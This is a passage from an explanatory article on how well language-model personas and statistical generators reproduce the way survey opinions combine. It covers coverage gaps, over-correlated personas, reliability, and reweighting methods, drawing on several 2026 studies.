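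They ran three statistical methods for comparison: independent sampling from each group's splits, a latent class model with two classes, and a *Gaussian copula*, which joins the splits through a matrix of pairwise correlations. For the last row of the table, they replaced the generated respondents with other real people, which was possible only in groups of 200 or more.

| Source of the respondents | World Values Survey: coverage gap | World Values Survey: off-support ratio | Election Studies: coverage gap | Election Studies: off-support ratio |
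|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 1.272 | 0.994 | 1.370 | 1.173 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.218 | 0.840 | 1.353 | 0.838 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.273 | 0.992 | 1.347 | 1.213 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 0.793 | 1.332 | 0.942 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.269 | 1.013 | 1.346 | 1.144 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 0.722 | 1.277 | 0.853 |
| Independent sampling | 1.158 | 0.989 | 1.250 | 1.078 |
| Two latent classes | 1.105 | 0.959 | 1.143 | 0.950 |
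| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 0.946 | 1.091 | 0.976 |
| Other humans | 1.001 | 1.001 | 1.000 | 1.002 |

All six models did worse than independent sampling on both surveys. Adding more respondents closes the gaps very slowly, even though they look small. In a subset of the World Values Survey groups, independent sampling needed about 10,000 generated respondents per group to cover 100 real people as well as another 100 real people would. Kumagae and Kaneko extrapolate that three of the models would need at least 500,000.

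The off-support ratios show that the models failed in different ways. In both surveys, the respondents generated by Gemini, Gemma and Llama clustered too closely around typical people. The other three models produced respondents unusually far from real ones, but only in the election survey. So the models more often left out kinds of people who really exist than produced combinations of opinions that almost nobody holds.

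A normal off-support ratio doesn't prove that a generator's combinations are realistic. On the World Values Survey, even independent sampling had a ratio of 0.989, probably because real correlations are much weaker than those in the loyal two-camp public. When correlations are weak, independent sampling puts most respondents in the middle, near many real people, and the problem appears only in the coverage gap.

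The result of the comparison with independent sampling also depends on which people we look at. It holds at the 90th percentile and above. But at the median, which describes coverage of a typical person, Gemma scored 1.144 on the World Values Survey and independent sampling scored 1.229. Gemini and Llama beat independent sampling at the median on both surveys. A contracted model can work quite well for a researcher who cares only about typical respondents, but badly for one who wants to find unusual ones.

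### What narrowed the gap

Some of the gap comes from wrong splits on individual questions rather than from how answers are combined. To separate the two, Kumagae and Kaneko applied *calibration to splits*, changing some of the generated answers until each question's split matched the human one. The models' coverage gaps fell to between 1.126 and 1.150 on the World Values Survey and between 1.178 and 1.232 on the election survey, so all six were better than independent sampling after calibration.

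Since both now had the right splits, the remaining difference roughly indicates how well the models captured combinations of answers. On the World Values Survey, independent sampling left a gap of about 0.16 above the human level. The connections in the models' answers closed between 5% and 20% of that gap, compared with about 75% for the copula. The models' percentages may be slightly too low, because calibration changes each answer without regard to the respondent's other answers and could break some connections that the model had got right.

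The calibration results also show that a per-question score would have revealed little. On the World Values Survey, the calibrated models and the three statistical methods all had an average Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.08 to 0.11 from the human splits, while their coverage gaps ranged from 1.04 to 1.16.

Giving the models all of a respondent's earlier answers, instead of up to three, lowered the coverage gap for every model on both surveys. Kumagae and Kaneko ran this test and the next ones on about 40 groups per survey. Gemma became clearly better than independent sampling on the World Values Survey (1.113 against 1.161), and Llama did on the election survey (1.156 against 1.266). Most models also produced more remote respondents with more answers. For example, GPT-5.4-nano's off-support ratio on the World Values Survey rose from 0.990 to 1.124, even though its coverage of real respondents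 improved.

Stronger models narrowed the gap in three cases out of four. The full GPT-5.4 lowered it from 1.270 to 1.199 on the World Values Survey and from 1.390 to 1.262 on the election survey. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than the cheaper Gemini model on the election survey but slightly worse on the World Values Survey. Both larger models contracted more, with off-support ratios of 0.69 on the World Values Survey. Letting GPT-5.4-nano reason before answering also reduced its gap, while changing the temperature made almost no difference to any model. None of these changes brought a model's gap down to the copula's.

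### Is the comparison fair?

Kumagae and Kaneko tested the statistical methods on the same people they had fitted them to, which gave these methods an advantage. To measure this advantage, they repeated the comparison in the larger groups, fitting each method to 100 people and testing it on 100 others. On the World Values Survey, the coverage gap rose from 1.047 to 1.088 for the copula and from 1.156 to 1.165 for independent sampling, but both methods still beat every model. On the election survey, Llama and independent sampling were practically tied, at 1.273 and 1.272.

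Even in the repeated test, the statistical methods still had a larger advantage, because they learned from 100 real people in each group while the models received only a description of the group. A researcher who already has 100 completed questionnaires from the right people may not need a model. The copula is therefore a standard to aim for, but it can't replace silicon respondents where no survey exists. The comparison still counts against the idea that models already capture how opinions combine, because a method that used only the correct split of answers to each question, with no information about how answers combine, covered the least typical people better than the models did.

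People skip some questions, but generated respondents rarely do. Distances based on fewer questions vary more, which makes the nearest human neighbour look closer and raises the coverage gap. Kumagae and Kaneko deleted some of the generated answers to imitate skipped questions. This reduced the coverage gap by 0.03 to 0.05 for the models on the election survey, but every model still did worse than independent sampling.

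Neither of the two ratios checks how common each kind of respondent is. Suppose the real public divides 50/50 between two camps and the generated one divides 80/20. Most members of the smaller camp would still have a generated neighbour nearby, so the coverage gap might hardly change, although every contested split would be wrong. A researcher therefore needs several of these measures at once:

| Measure | Wrong splits | Scrambled combinations | Missing kinds of people | Respondents unlike anyone real |
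|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-question scores | Yes | No | Only if the splits change | No |
| Correlations between group averages | Only if groups differ in the wrong ways | Not within groups | No | No |
| Self-correlation distance | Hardly | Yes, for pairs of questions | Only if the correlations change | Only if the correlations change |
| Respondent coverage gap | Partly, mixed with other faults | Yes | Yes | No |
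| Off-support ratio | Sometimes | Only if real correlations are strong | No | Yes |

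## Do personas restore the way opinions go together?

Many of the generated respondents compared so far came from persona prompting, in which a model answers as a described person. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023) popularised the method. According to *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, got the direction of several differences in Americans' political attitudes right when answering from demographic profiles.

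When a model answers as a persona, its answers do fit together, but usually far more closely than real people's answers do. A persona should get around the problem of independent sampling because every answer is based on the same description. This should work even if the researcher asks each question in a new conversation, as long as the description is included each time.

### Personas follow the party line

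Bang and colleagues gave language models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of respondents to three American surveys and had the models answer as those people. Each survey covered five separate policy areas. The personas' answers to questions from different areas, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's answers. Party membership explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in the personas' answers as in real people's.

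All three models answered one of the surveys, which had 14 questions. The table shows each simulated public relative to the human one, so 1 would be a perfect match. The last column gives the range for two separate human samples across the three surveys.

| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-6.1-Sol | Two human samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between policy areas | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 | 0.98–1.08 |
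| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 | 0.98–1.09 |
| Spread of opinion within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 1.00–1.04 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 | 1.01–1.20 |

Suppose the human correlation were 0.15, the average that Baldassarri and Gelman found for American political issues. Multiplying it by 1.6 gives 0.24. Multiplying it by 4.6 gives 0.69, which is slightly more than in the loyal two-camp public and would make simulated ordinary citizens look like devoted partisans.

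GPT-6.1-Sol, the most advanced of the three, did worst on every row. It also answered all of a persona's questions in one reply, which may have made its answers more consistent, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the model.

Correcting the splits doesn't remove the excess coherence. When Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers to this survey until every question's split matched the human one, the correlations between areas were still 1.54 times the human level for Qwen and 2.43 times for Gemma. They then matched the splits within each party and compared the personas with independent sampling from each party's splits, which links answers only through party. On all three surveys, Gemma's personas were further from the human correlations than the independently sampled respondents, while Qwen's were closer.

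### Noise can hide the problem

Researchers often try to make personas less stereotyped by raising the temperature, telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or adding a life story. These changes can lower the correlations between their opinions without making the personas more realistic.

Random noise weakens correlations, as the formula for noisy survey answers showed, so enough noise can bring an excessive correlation down to the human level. The correlation then matches exactly, but many of the personas would give different answers if asked again.

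*Test–retest reliability* can reveal this. For people, it is the correlation between the answers they give on two occasions. For personas, Bang and colleagues calculated it from the probabilities that the model assigned to each answer:

reliability = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within a persona)

Most respondents to one of the surveys answered it again ten days later, which provided a human standard. On Qwen, the usual remedies reached only 33% to 59% of that standard. Plain personas were already noisy, at 52%. A higher temperature lowered the figure to 34%, a first-person backstory to 33%, and an instruction to be diverse to 44%.

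If someone surveyed this simulated public twice, opinions would seem to shift when nothing had happened. With the remedies, Qwen's personas moved from one side of a scale to the other in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real respondents.

The other two models were less noisy. Most of Gemma's personas reached at least 85% of human reliability, and GPT-6.1-Sol's were at least as reliable as people. The remedies had too little effect on these models. On its own, the diversity instruction lowered the correlations between areas by at most about 15%. It also made members of the same party more alike. On GPT-6.1-Sol, the spread of opinion within a party fell from 41% of the human level to 33%. On Gemma, every persona that received the instruction gave the same answer about whether an atheist should be allowed to teach.

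Bang and colleagues also made Qwen's noisy personas answer consistently, to see how their opinions correlated without the noise. They measured *correlation error*, the distance between the human table of correlations and the simulated one. Two human samples differ by 1.10 on this measure. The noisy personas had errors of 1.46 to 1.87, and the consistent ones had errors of 2.24 to 2.54.

### Giving personas lasting disagreements

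Real members of a party disagree with it on particular issues, and most of them still disagree a week later. Bang and colleagues tried to build such disagreements into the personas. Their method, called Latent-Predisposition Personas, has five steps:

1. *Engagement.* Each persona follows politics closely (with probability 0.25), somewhat (0.35) or rarely (0.40).
2. *Values.* The persona receives a random rating of how important each of six values is to it, such as tradition, security and personal success.
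3. *Deviations from the party.* For each policy area, the method draws a number z from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The description says that the persona's views are typical of people with the same politics if z is within 0.4k of zero, somewhat more liberal or conservative if z is within 1.2k, and noticeably so beyond that. The scale k is 1.6 for moderately engaged personas and 0.6 for the least engaged. The most engaged have no deviations.
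4. *Sharpening.* The method raises the model's probability for each answer to the power 1/0.15 and rescales the results to add up to 1. Probabilities of 60% and 40% become 94% and 6%, so the persona nearly always gives the same answer.
5. *Calibration.* The method shifts probability along the answer scale until the splits match published human figures, either overall or within each party. Personas keep their order, so one that was more conservative than another on a question doesn't become less so.

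With these settings, moderately engaged personas depart noticeably from their party in about 5% of policy areas, and the least engaged personas do so in about 47%. One persona is a strong Democrat in his thirties who rarely follows politics. Compared with people who have similar politics, he is noticeably more liberal on regulating banks and more conservative on taxes.

To compare the method fairly with noisier ones, Bang and colleagues adjusted each kind of persona to 90% of human reliability and matched the splits within each party. The table shows the correlation error for the method and for the best competing persona that could reach this reliability.

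| Survey and model | Two human samples | New method | Best other persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions, Qwen | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| Policy opinions, Gemma | 1.10 | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| General Social Survey, Qwen | 0.72 | 1.11 | 1.36 |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 0.72 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

The new method had the lowest error in all six rows. In the best case, it removed about two thirds of the error beyond the difference between two human samples, and in the worst case, less than a fifth. In the last row, the advantage could easily be due to chance.

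When each kind of persona used its best settings from development, the new method was clearly better than the others in only one of the six cases. How much it helps therefore depends on whether the personas need to be stable. Noisy personas might be enough for a single snapshot of the correlations, but not for questioning the same simulated people repeatedly. On Gemma, the new personas were too stable, switching sides in only 0.4% of cases, compared with 8.1% for real people.

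Most of the improvement came from the personas' deviations from their party. Leaving them out raised Gemma's error on the first survey from 1.84 to 2.36. Replacing the new attributes with unrelated ones, such as hobbies and routines, raised Qwen's error from 1.68 to 2.10, so the gain doesn't come from longer descriptions. Shifting the plain personas' answers by the same random deviations, without mentioning them to the model, worked almost as well for Qwen but hardly helped Gemma.

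A weakness of the method is that the researcher invents the variety. The deviations are random and independent across policy areas, so we can't learn from them which Democrats are conservative on taxes, or what else those people believe. The description also has to name every policy area. When it covered only three of the five, Qwen's answers in the other two were as over-correlated as before. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each deviation too literally, to every question in its area, which made the correlations within areas about twice as strong as in humans. When the splits were matched within each party, it did worse with this method than with simpler personas.

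### The same fault outside party politics

The fault is not limited to American party politics, where models have presumably read a great deal about what Democrats and Republicans believe. Two audits by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also found it using data from a workplace survey, in which 263 Lithuanian employees rated 68 statements about their performance, their engagement at work and their attitudes to change.

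For the second audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026, *Probable but Not Valid*) had 47 ordinary language models answer as 100 of these employees, using 11 details such as age, position and sector. The average correlation between statements was 0.22 among the employees and 0.36 for the median model. A single scale captured 28% of the variation in the employees' answers and 49% in the median model's. The models' answers were often too coherent, but a few models came close to the human correlation, including GPT-5.4-mini at 0.23.

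A weak questionnaire could look better when tested on generated respondents than on people, because the generated answers are too coherent. Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of how consistent the answers to questions on the same topic are, had a median of 0.81 for the employees and 0.88 for the median model. In the first audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tried instructing the models to avoid bias and showing them some real people's complete answers as examples, but neither closed the gap.

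The second audit also covered 14 *decision models*, a new kind of model that returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. Their median correlation of 0.28 was closer to the human level, but the pattern of correlations was worse. Among the employees, statements on the same topic had a correlation 0.16 higher on average than statements on different topics. For 13 of the 14 decision models, this difference was smaller, sometimes only 0.02. Their personas tended to be positive or negative about everything, so the average correlation was close to the human level even though the opinions were not connected in the same way.

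These models also show that matching the splits better can make the combinations less accurate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė scored both on scales where 1 is a perfect match. They first rounded the model Jev 1.13's average prediction for each question to the nearest answer, and the results scored 0.77 for splits and 0.66 for the pattern of correlations. When they instead drew each answer at random from the model's probabilities, the scores were 0.91 and 0.35. The random draws restored the variety of answers to each question, but each draw was independent of the others.

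Newer models don't seem to be fixing this problem. In 5 of 10 product lines, the newest ordinary model had a lower overall score than an earlier one, by more than chance would explain. The newest model didn't score higher by more than chance in any line.

### Why descriptions have so much influence

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, looked for the source of the excess coherence. They took 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and described each one to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini using 31 details, which covered country, life situation and the person's own ratings of 21 values. The models then answered 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and climate change. The researchers asked each question in a separate conversation so the models couldn't copy their earlier answers.

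The description explained 19% of the variation in the real people's answers, but 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. Noise in the human answers is unlikely to explain the difference, because more than three quarters of the variation in a typical human answer would have to be noise to close the gap with GPT-5-mini.

These percentages help to explain the correlations. If the description is the only thing linking a persona's answers, and it explains shares R₁² and R₂² of the variation in two of them, then

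size of correlation ≤ √(R₁² × R₂²)

For two average questions, the limit is 0.19 with the human shares and about 0.7 with the models' shares. Suchecki and Florès summarised the actual correlations as an effective number of dimensions, which for 15 questions equals

15 / (1 + 14 × average squared correlation)

The study found 9.7 dimensions in people's opinions, 5.0 in those of Gemini's personas and 5.3 in those of GPT-5-mini's. Working backwards from these figures gives a typical correlation between opinions of about 0.20 for people and 0.36 to 0.38 for personas.

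If a model gave the description only the weight it deserves, its answers would probably be less correlated than real people's, even if the same details affected every answer in the same way, which they don't. Real people's answers are linked by things the description leaves out, and the models make up for those missing links by relying too heavily on what it includes.

The models relied especially on persona details that sounded like the question. For the question of whether the government should reduce income differences, a persona's rating of equal treatment accounted for 67% of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. Among real people it accounted for 14%, and their country mattered more. But the models didn't generally depend on a single suggestive detail. Averaged over all the questions, the most influential detail accounted for about 36% of the explained variation for both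 GPT-5-mini and people.

Relying on the same few values for many questions would make a model's answers correlated. How much a persona cared about understanding different people was among the three details that most influenced GPT-5-mini's answers on 8 of the 15 questions. Hiding the top three details for each question about halved the variation in answers that the persona description explained, and the model then relied on a few of the remaining details.

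Asking the same persona repeatedly didn't reproduce the differences between people with the same background. The variation between GPT-5-mini's repeated answers was only 12% as large as the human variation that the persona description left unexplained.

In the European sample, 20% of people said they were not at all interested in politics, but only 0.1% of the personas did. Such people tend to have the least organised opinions, so leaving them out probably makes a simulated public look more coherent too.

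### Simulated citizens who agree too much

Studying only correlations can miss a simpler failure, in which nearly all the personas agree. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), 640 Korean personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions. The personas were balanced by sex, age, education and region, and each had a written life story. With GPT-6-sol, every persona took the same side on balancing work and family, compared with 61% of Koreans. On a housing question, 98% of the personas chose a position that had 53% support in the human survey.

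Across demographic groups, the personas' figures differed from the human figures by an average of 29 percentage points. Jang, Min and colleagues also compared pairs of groups 110 times to see which favoured a position more. The personas matched the human direction in 49 comparisons and reversed it in 51, and the other 10 were ties. None of the five other models they tried matched the human direction in more than half of the comparisons.

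With the original questionnaire, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people from the same group. This kind of clustering shows up as contraction in the coverage gap.

The personas' opinions were not very stable either. When six personas debated for three rounds, between 35% and 50% changed sides. In five of the six models, nearly the same overall change occurred when each persona spoke without seeing what the others said, so a researcher could mistake instability for persuasion or open-mindedness. A one-line reminder of a persona's starting position sharply reduced the change.

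### Does it help to know more about each person?

Adding more text to a description doesn't necessarily add information about a real person. In the Korean study, answers based on demographic details alone differed from the human survey by an average of 30 points, and answers based on full life stories differed by 31. Ordinary background details contain little information about a person. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a statistical model on 163 of the Lithuanian employees to predict answers from the same details that the language models saw. For other employees, its forecasts were only 1.0% better than predicting the overall split of answers for everyone.

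Interviews are more promising because people can explain where they differ from what their background suggests. Park and colleagues built agents from interviews with 1,052 Americans and tested them on survey questions withheld from the agents. According to Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, these agents matched people's answers almost as closely as people matched their own answers two weeks later, and agents given only demographic details did worse.

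An agent can match many answers without capturing what distinguishes people. If 80% of people support a policy, an agent that always supports it will be right 80% of the time, but its answers won't show who disagrees. Tests that look at those differences have been less encouraging. Suchecki and Florès describe work by Peng and colleagues (2026) on *digital twins*, personas built from extensive data about particular people. Across 19 studies, the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the real people averaged about 0.2, which means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people. Richer data made the twins more varied but didn't recover each person's exact answers.

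Few tests of richer personas look directly at how opinions combine. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Jia and colleagues, who built personas from a Dutch panel's earlier answers and compared the personas' answers with the same people's later ones. They found that personas could reproduce the split of answers more accurately and still predict individuals poorly and distort the clusters of respondents. Chidichimo and colleagues also tested nine models and found that richer profiles improved predictions for some and worsened them for others.

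Jang, Min and colleagues also used real records, building agents from the survey answers of 498 people connected with a 2017 Korean public consultation on nuclear reactors. The agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed.

### Which uses of personas are justified?

The evidence best supports using personas to find arguments. In the Korean debates, the personas nearly doubled the number of different reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Someone preparing a consultation could use a list of these reasons without claiming to know how many people accept each one. Personas could also help find confusing questions in a draft survey, but not estimate how reliable the survey will be, because they make it look too consistent.

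Using personas to compare broad groups is riskier. Suchecki and Florès think personas are suitable for this, and the Lithuanian audits give some support. When Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed a persona from a manager to an ordinary employee or vice versa, answers moved in the right direction and by about as much as the real groups differed. But the Korean personas predicted the direction of group differences no better than chance. Researchers therefore need human data on similar questions from the same country before relying on such comparisons.

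Personas poorly predict how much a message will change people's minds. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which news-style messages moved real people's opinions on the relevant issue by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Qwen's plain personas moved by 0.64, and the researchers' new personas moved by 0.39 to 0.48, still roughly four to five times the human shift.

Plain personas are hard to justify for studying which opinions go together. Personas with lasting disagreements are better when a researcher has published splits for each party and needs respondents who answer consistently. But their correlations are still further from the human ones than those of a second human sample would be. Bang and colleagues themselves say that a simulated public can't replace a survey when the aim is to learn what people think.

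## Can a system match both the splits and the combinations?

A system can match both if it learns from *linked answers*, meaning answers to several questions from the same people. The methods differ mainly in whose linked answers they need. Some need completed questionnaires from the population they imitate. Others borrow from people in other countries, or rely on whatever a language model has picked up in training. (The personas with lasting disagreements needed only published splits, but their disagreements were random.)

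### Generators fitted to completed questionnaires

A Gaussian copula treats each answer as a sign of where a person stands on a hidden bell curve. If 30% of people say yes to a question, the top 30% of the curve counts as a yes. Kumagae and Kaneko generated respondents this way in four steps:

1. Rank the answers to each question and convert the ranks into positions on a bell curve. People who gave the same answer share a position.
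2. Calculate the correlation between positions for every pair of questions. In about half of the groups, the people who had answered every question were fewer than the questions, so Kumagae and Kaneko also pulled these estimates towards zero to limit the effect of chance.
3. Draw a new set of positions, one per question, with those correlations.
4. Convert each position into the answer found at that point in the question's split.

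The last step keeps the split on each question right, and the correlations link the answers. In tests, the copula covered real respondents better than any language model did.

Converting the hidden positions back to answers weakens the correlations when questions have few options. For two yes/no questions that split 50/50, a correlation of r between the hidden positions produces a correlation of (2/π) × arcsin(r) between the answers. In the loyal two-camp public, the correlation measured in step 2 would be 0.64, but the correlation between the generated answers would be only 0.44. A researcher could correct this by setting the correlation between the hidden positions to 0.84.

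A copula with the correct correlations can still get the combinations wrong, because it uses only pairs of questions. Even if it matched all 45 correlations in the loyal public exactly, about 52% of its respondents would give all ten answers from one camp's line, compared with 35% of the loyal public, and 4% would split their answers 5–5, compared with 0.15%. These differences arise because the copula spreads people along a continuous scale, whereas the loyal public has two camps and almost nobody between them.

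The answers to some questions, such as one about religion, have no natural order. Kumagae and Kaneko ranked these answers by their code numbers in the data file. The splits are still correct, but the links to other questions depend on an arbitrary numbering.

A latent class generator draws a class for each respondent, then draws each answer from that class's split. The share of people with a given profile is therefore

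share = Σ over classes of (class size × product of the class's shares for each answer)

Answers are unrelated within a class, so all the links come from differences between classes. With two classes of sizes s and 1 − s,

p11 − pq = s(1 − s) × (gap between the classes on question 1) × (gap on question 2)

For the two loyal camps, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, which gives the correlation of 0.64. Two classes reproduce that public completely, including how rare the 5–5 profiles are.

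A model with only two classes can't reproduce every public's opinions. If answers to questions 1 and 2 are negatively correlated, the class more likely to say yes to question 1 is less likely to say yes to question 2. If questions 2 and 3 are also negatively correlated, that same class is more likely to say yes to question 3, so questions 1 and 3 must be positively correlated. But among the 13 people who voted on a chatbot's opinions, reminders and jokes, all three pairs of votes were negatively correlated. A copula or a model with more classes could match those correlations.

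Statisticians have used latent classes for years to publish artificial records in place of confidential ones. For example, *Privacy Protection for Youth Risk Behavior Using Bayesian Data Synthesis* (2022) applies them to a survey of teenagers. The commonly used version estimates the number of classes from the data, as *Bayesian Data Synthesis and Disclosure Risk Quantification* (2018) explains.

Neither method uses a language model, but both are hard to beat. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė fitted a copula to the answers of some of the Lithuanian employees in their sample and compared its output with the answers of 100 others. On a score that combines six properties, including splits, correlations and reliability, the copula got 0.82 and the best of 37 language models got 0.81. Those 100 employees' real answers got 0.89.

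### What a small pilot can add

A researcher may have only a few completed questionnaires from a pilot survey. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, fine-tuned a small language model on data from 74 of the 1,466 South Koreans who had rated 36 claims about COVID-19. They then had it predict the other respondents' ratings from their backgrounds and attitudes.

One test measured how well models reproduced the links between 12 personal characteristics and the ability to tell true claims from false ones. The best fine-tuned version scored 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A prompted model that had seen no pilot answers scored 0.80, and a fine-tuned version that wrote out its answers as text scored 0.60. The pilot answers helped much more with matching how much this ability varied across people. None of these scores measures which individual ratings went together.

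Choi and colleagues also tried a statistical correction that uses the pilot to adjust a model's average for each question. The correction produces one number per question and no respondents, so it can't improve the combinations.

### Borrowing connections from other populations

Huang and colleagues designed FullRespondent-LLM for populations that haven't answered the questionnaire at all. It uses two language models, both fine-tuned on people elsewhere, and has three stages:

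1. *Splits.* The first model learns from single answers. Given a person's background and a question, it returns a probability for each option. Averaging these probabilities over the people in a group gives the group's predicted split.
2. *Combinations.* The second model learns from complete questionnaires. It answers one question at a time, in random order, with all of the respondent's earlier answers in view. For each target respondent it writes 16 candidate profiles.
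3. *Reweighting.* The method changes how often each candidate profile appears until the splits match those from the first stage. It then draws the final respondents from the reweighted candidates.

Many reweightings would match the splits. Huang and colleagues choose the one that changes the candidates' distribution least, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the distribution of candidate profiles, they look for the distribution Q with the required splits that minimises

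D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(y) × log(Q(y) / P(y))

where the sum covers all profiles y. The divergence is zero when Q and P are the same. The solution multiplies each profile's share by one weight for each answer it contains:

Q(y) = P(y) × w₁(y₁) × w₂(y₂) × … × wₙ(yₙ)

An old procedure called *iterative proportional fitting* finds these weights. It rescales the profiles' weights to match the first question's split, then the second's, and so on. Each correction slightly disturbs the earlier ones, so the procedure repeats the cycle until all the splits match.

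Suppose the second model proposes a public in which 60% say yes to each of two questions, but the first model predicts that both split 50/50. The adjustment proceeds as follows:

| | Yes to both | Yes to first only | Yes to second only | No to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| After correcting question 1 | 0.417 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| After correcting question 2 | 0.385 | 0.091 | 0.115 | 0.409 |
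| Final result | 0.397 | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.397 |
| Independent sampling | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The connection between the answers stays the same when measured by the *odds ratio*, which is the product of the two matching cells divided by the product of the two mixed ones. Independent answers would have an odds ratio of 1. Here it is 0.5 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 15 in the proposal and still 15 at the end, because every weight appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, and so cancels. The correlation rises slightly, from 0.58 to 0.59, because it also depends on the splits.

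Changing answers one by one would distort the combinations more. To lower the share answering yes from 60% to 50%, a researcher could change one yes in six to a no, separately for each question. The splits would be just as accurate, but the share saying yes to both would fall to 34.7% and the odds ratio to about 5. Kumagae and Kaneko calibrated language models this way.

### Two sources of error

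Huang and colleagues prove that the remaining error divides exactly into two parts. Let T be the real public, Q the method's result, and Q* the result it would have reached with the true splits. Then

D(T‖Q) = D(T‖Q*) + D(Q*‖Q)

The first part is the error in how answers depend on each other, and the second is the error from wrong splits. Suppose the real public is the loyal one, with 0.41 in each matching cell and 0.09 in each mixed cell, and the first model wrongly predicts that 55% say yes to each question. Starting from the same proposal, the total error is 0.0083, of which 0.0020 comes from the dependence and 0.0063 from the splits. In this case, the developer should improve the first model before the second.

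Reweighting the candidates to match the true splits cannot increase this divergence from the real public, but reweighting them to match the first model's predicted splits can if those predictions are worse than the splits already in the candidates.

The proof also assumes that every real profile appears among the candidates, because reweighting can't create a profile that the second model never proposed. The worst error in matching a predicted split fell from 20 percentage points with one candidate per person to 0.1 with 16.

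### How well does it work?

Huang and colleagues tested the method on the European Social Survey, in which people rate how closely descriptions of someone's values fit themselves. Several questions measure each value, so the test also covers consistency, as measured by Cronbach's alpha. For n questions,

alpha = n/(n − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

If the answers are unrelated, the variance of the total is the sum of the questions' variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one question tend to score high on the others, the total varies more and alpha approaches 1. In the two-camp model, the ten questions have an alpha of 0.95 at a loyalty of 0.9, and 0.50 at a loyalty of 0.65.

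The table shows results for 7,312 people in five countries that the models had not seen in training, with Qwen as the underlying language model. The first two columns use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where 0 is a perfect match. A combination here is a set of answers to the two or three questions about the same value.

| | Error on single questions | Error on combinations | Error in alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
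| No survey training | 0.084 | 0.175 | 0.625 |
| Single-question training | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| Sequential training | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| Full method | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |

Single-question training gets the splits right and makes the questionnaire look almost useless, since its answers are nearly unrelated. Sequential training largely repairs alpha but gets the splits wrong. The full method is as accurate on single questions as the model trained only for them, and cuts the error on combinations by about three quarters. (The first two columns aren't comparable with each other, because Huang and colleagues calculated the error on single questions within small groups of people.)

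Huang and colleagues compared the methods on two surveys, using two language models and three kinds of test. The full method had the lowest error on combinations and in alpha in all 12 cases.

However, questions about the same value are the easiest to link. For combinations across two different values, the full method's error in the unseen countries was 0.081, compared with 0.142 for single-question training. That is a reduction of 43%, instead of the 77% for questions about the same value. Bundles of political opinions also cross subjects, so the smaller improvement is probably closer to what the method would achieve on them.

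The advantage over sequential training may also be overstated, because the sequential model in the table always answered in the same order. In a test on new questions in familiar countries, that model's error on combinations was 0.047. The method's own second stage, which uses random orders, had an error of 0.028 before reweighting. Reweighting lowered it to 0.022, so most of the improvement came from better sequential training.

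The method doesn't need a huge survey. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of test after training it on only 1,000 people. Its error on combinations was 0.022, about half the 0.042 for single-question training on the same people and close to the 0.021 for the full method trained on 28,268. Its error on single questions was 0.054, more than twice the 0.024 with the large sample. The small and large tests used different target groups, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that learning the connections takes fewer people than learning the splits.

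The generated respondents still differ clearly from a second sample of people. On new questions in familiar countries, with the full training data, the method's error was 0.021 on combinations and 0.078 in alpha. Two human samples differed by less than 0.001 on combinations and by 0.007 in alpha.

### When the order of the questions changes the public

A language model can also generate linked answers without training on survey data. It answers one question, then uses that answer to help predict its answer to the next. But the answers may depend on which question comes first.

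Suppose a model predicts that half of a city's residents support car-free streets, and that 80% of those supporters also want higher parking charges. That means 40% of residents support both measures. Asked in the other order, the model predicts that half support the charges and that 60% of those people want car-free streets, which means only 30% support both. Each prediction is plausible on its own, but no single joint distribution of opinions fits them all.

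In November 2026, Wu and Xiao reported this fault in the decision model Jev. They started with the real split on one question about racial discrimination and had Jev fill in answers to two more, on the state of race relations and how to improve them. Reversing the order in which Jev answered those two questions moved 11.9% of the generated public from one combination of answers to another. With questions about investments and debts, reversing the order moved 8.8%.

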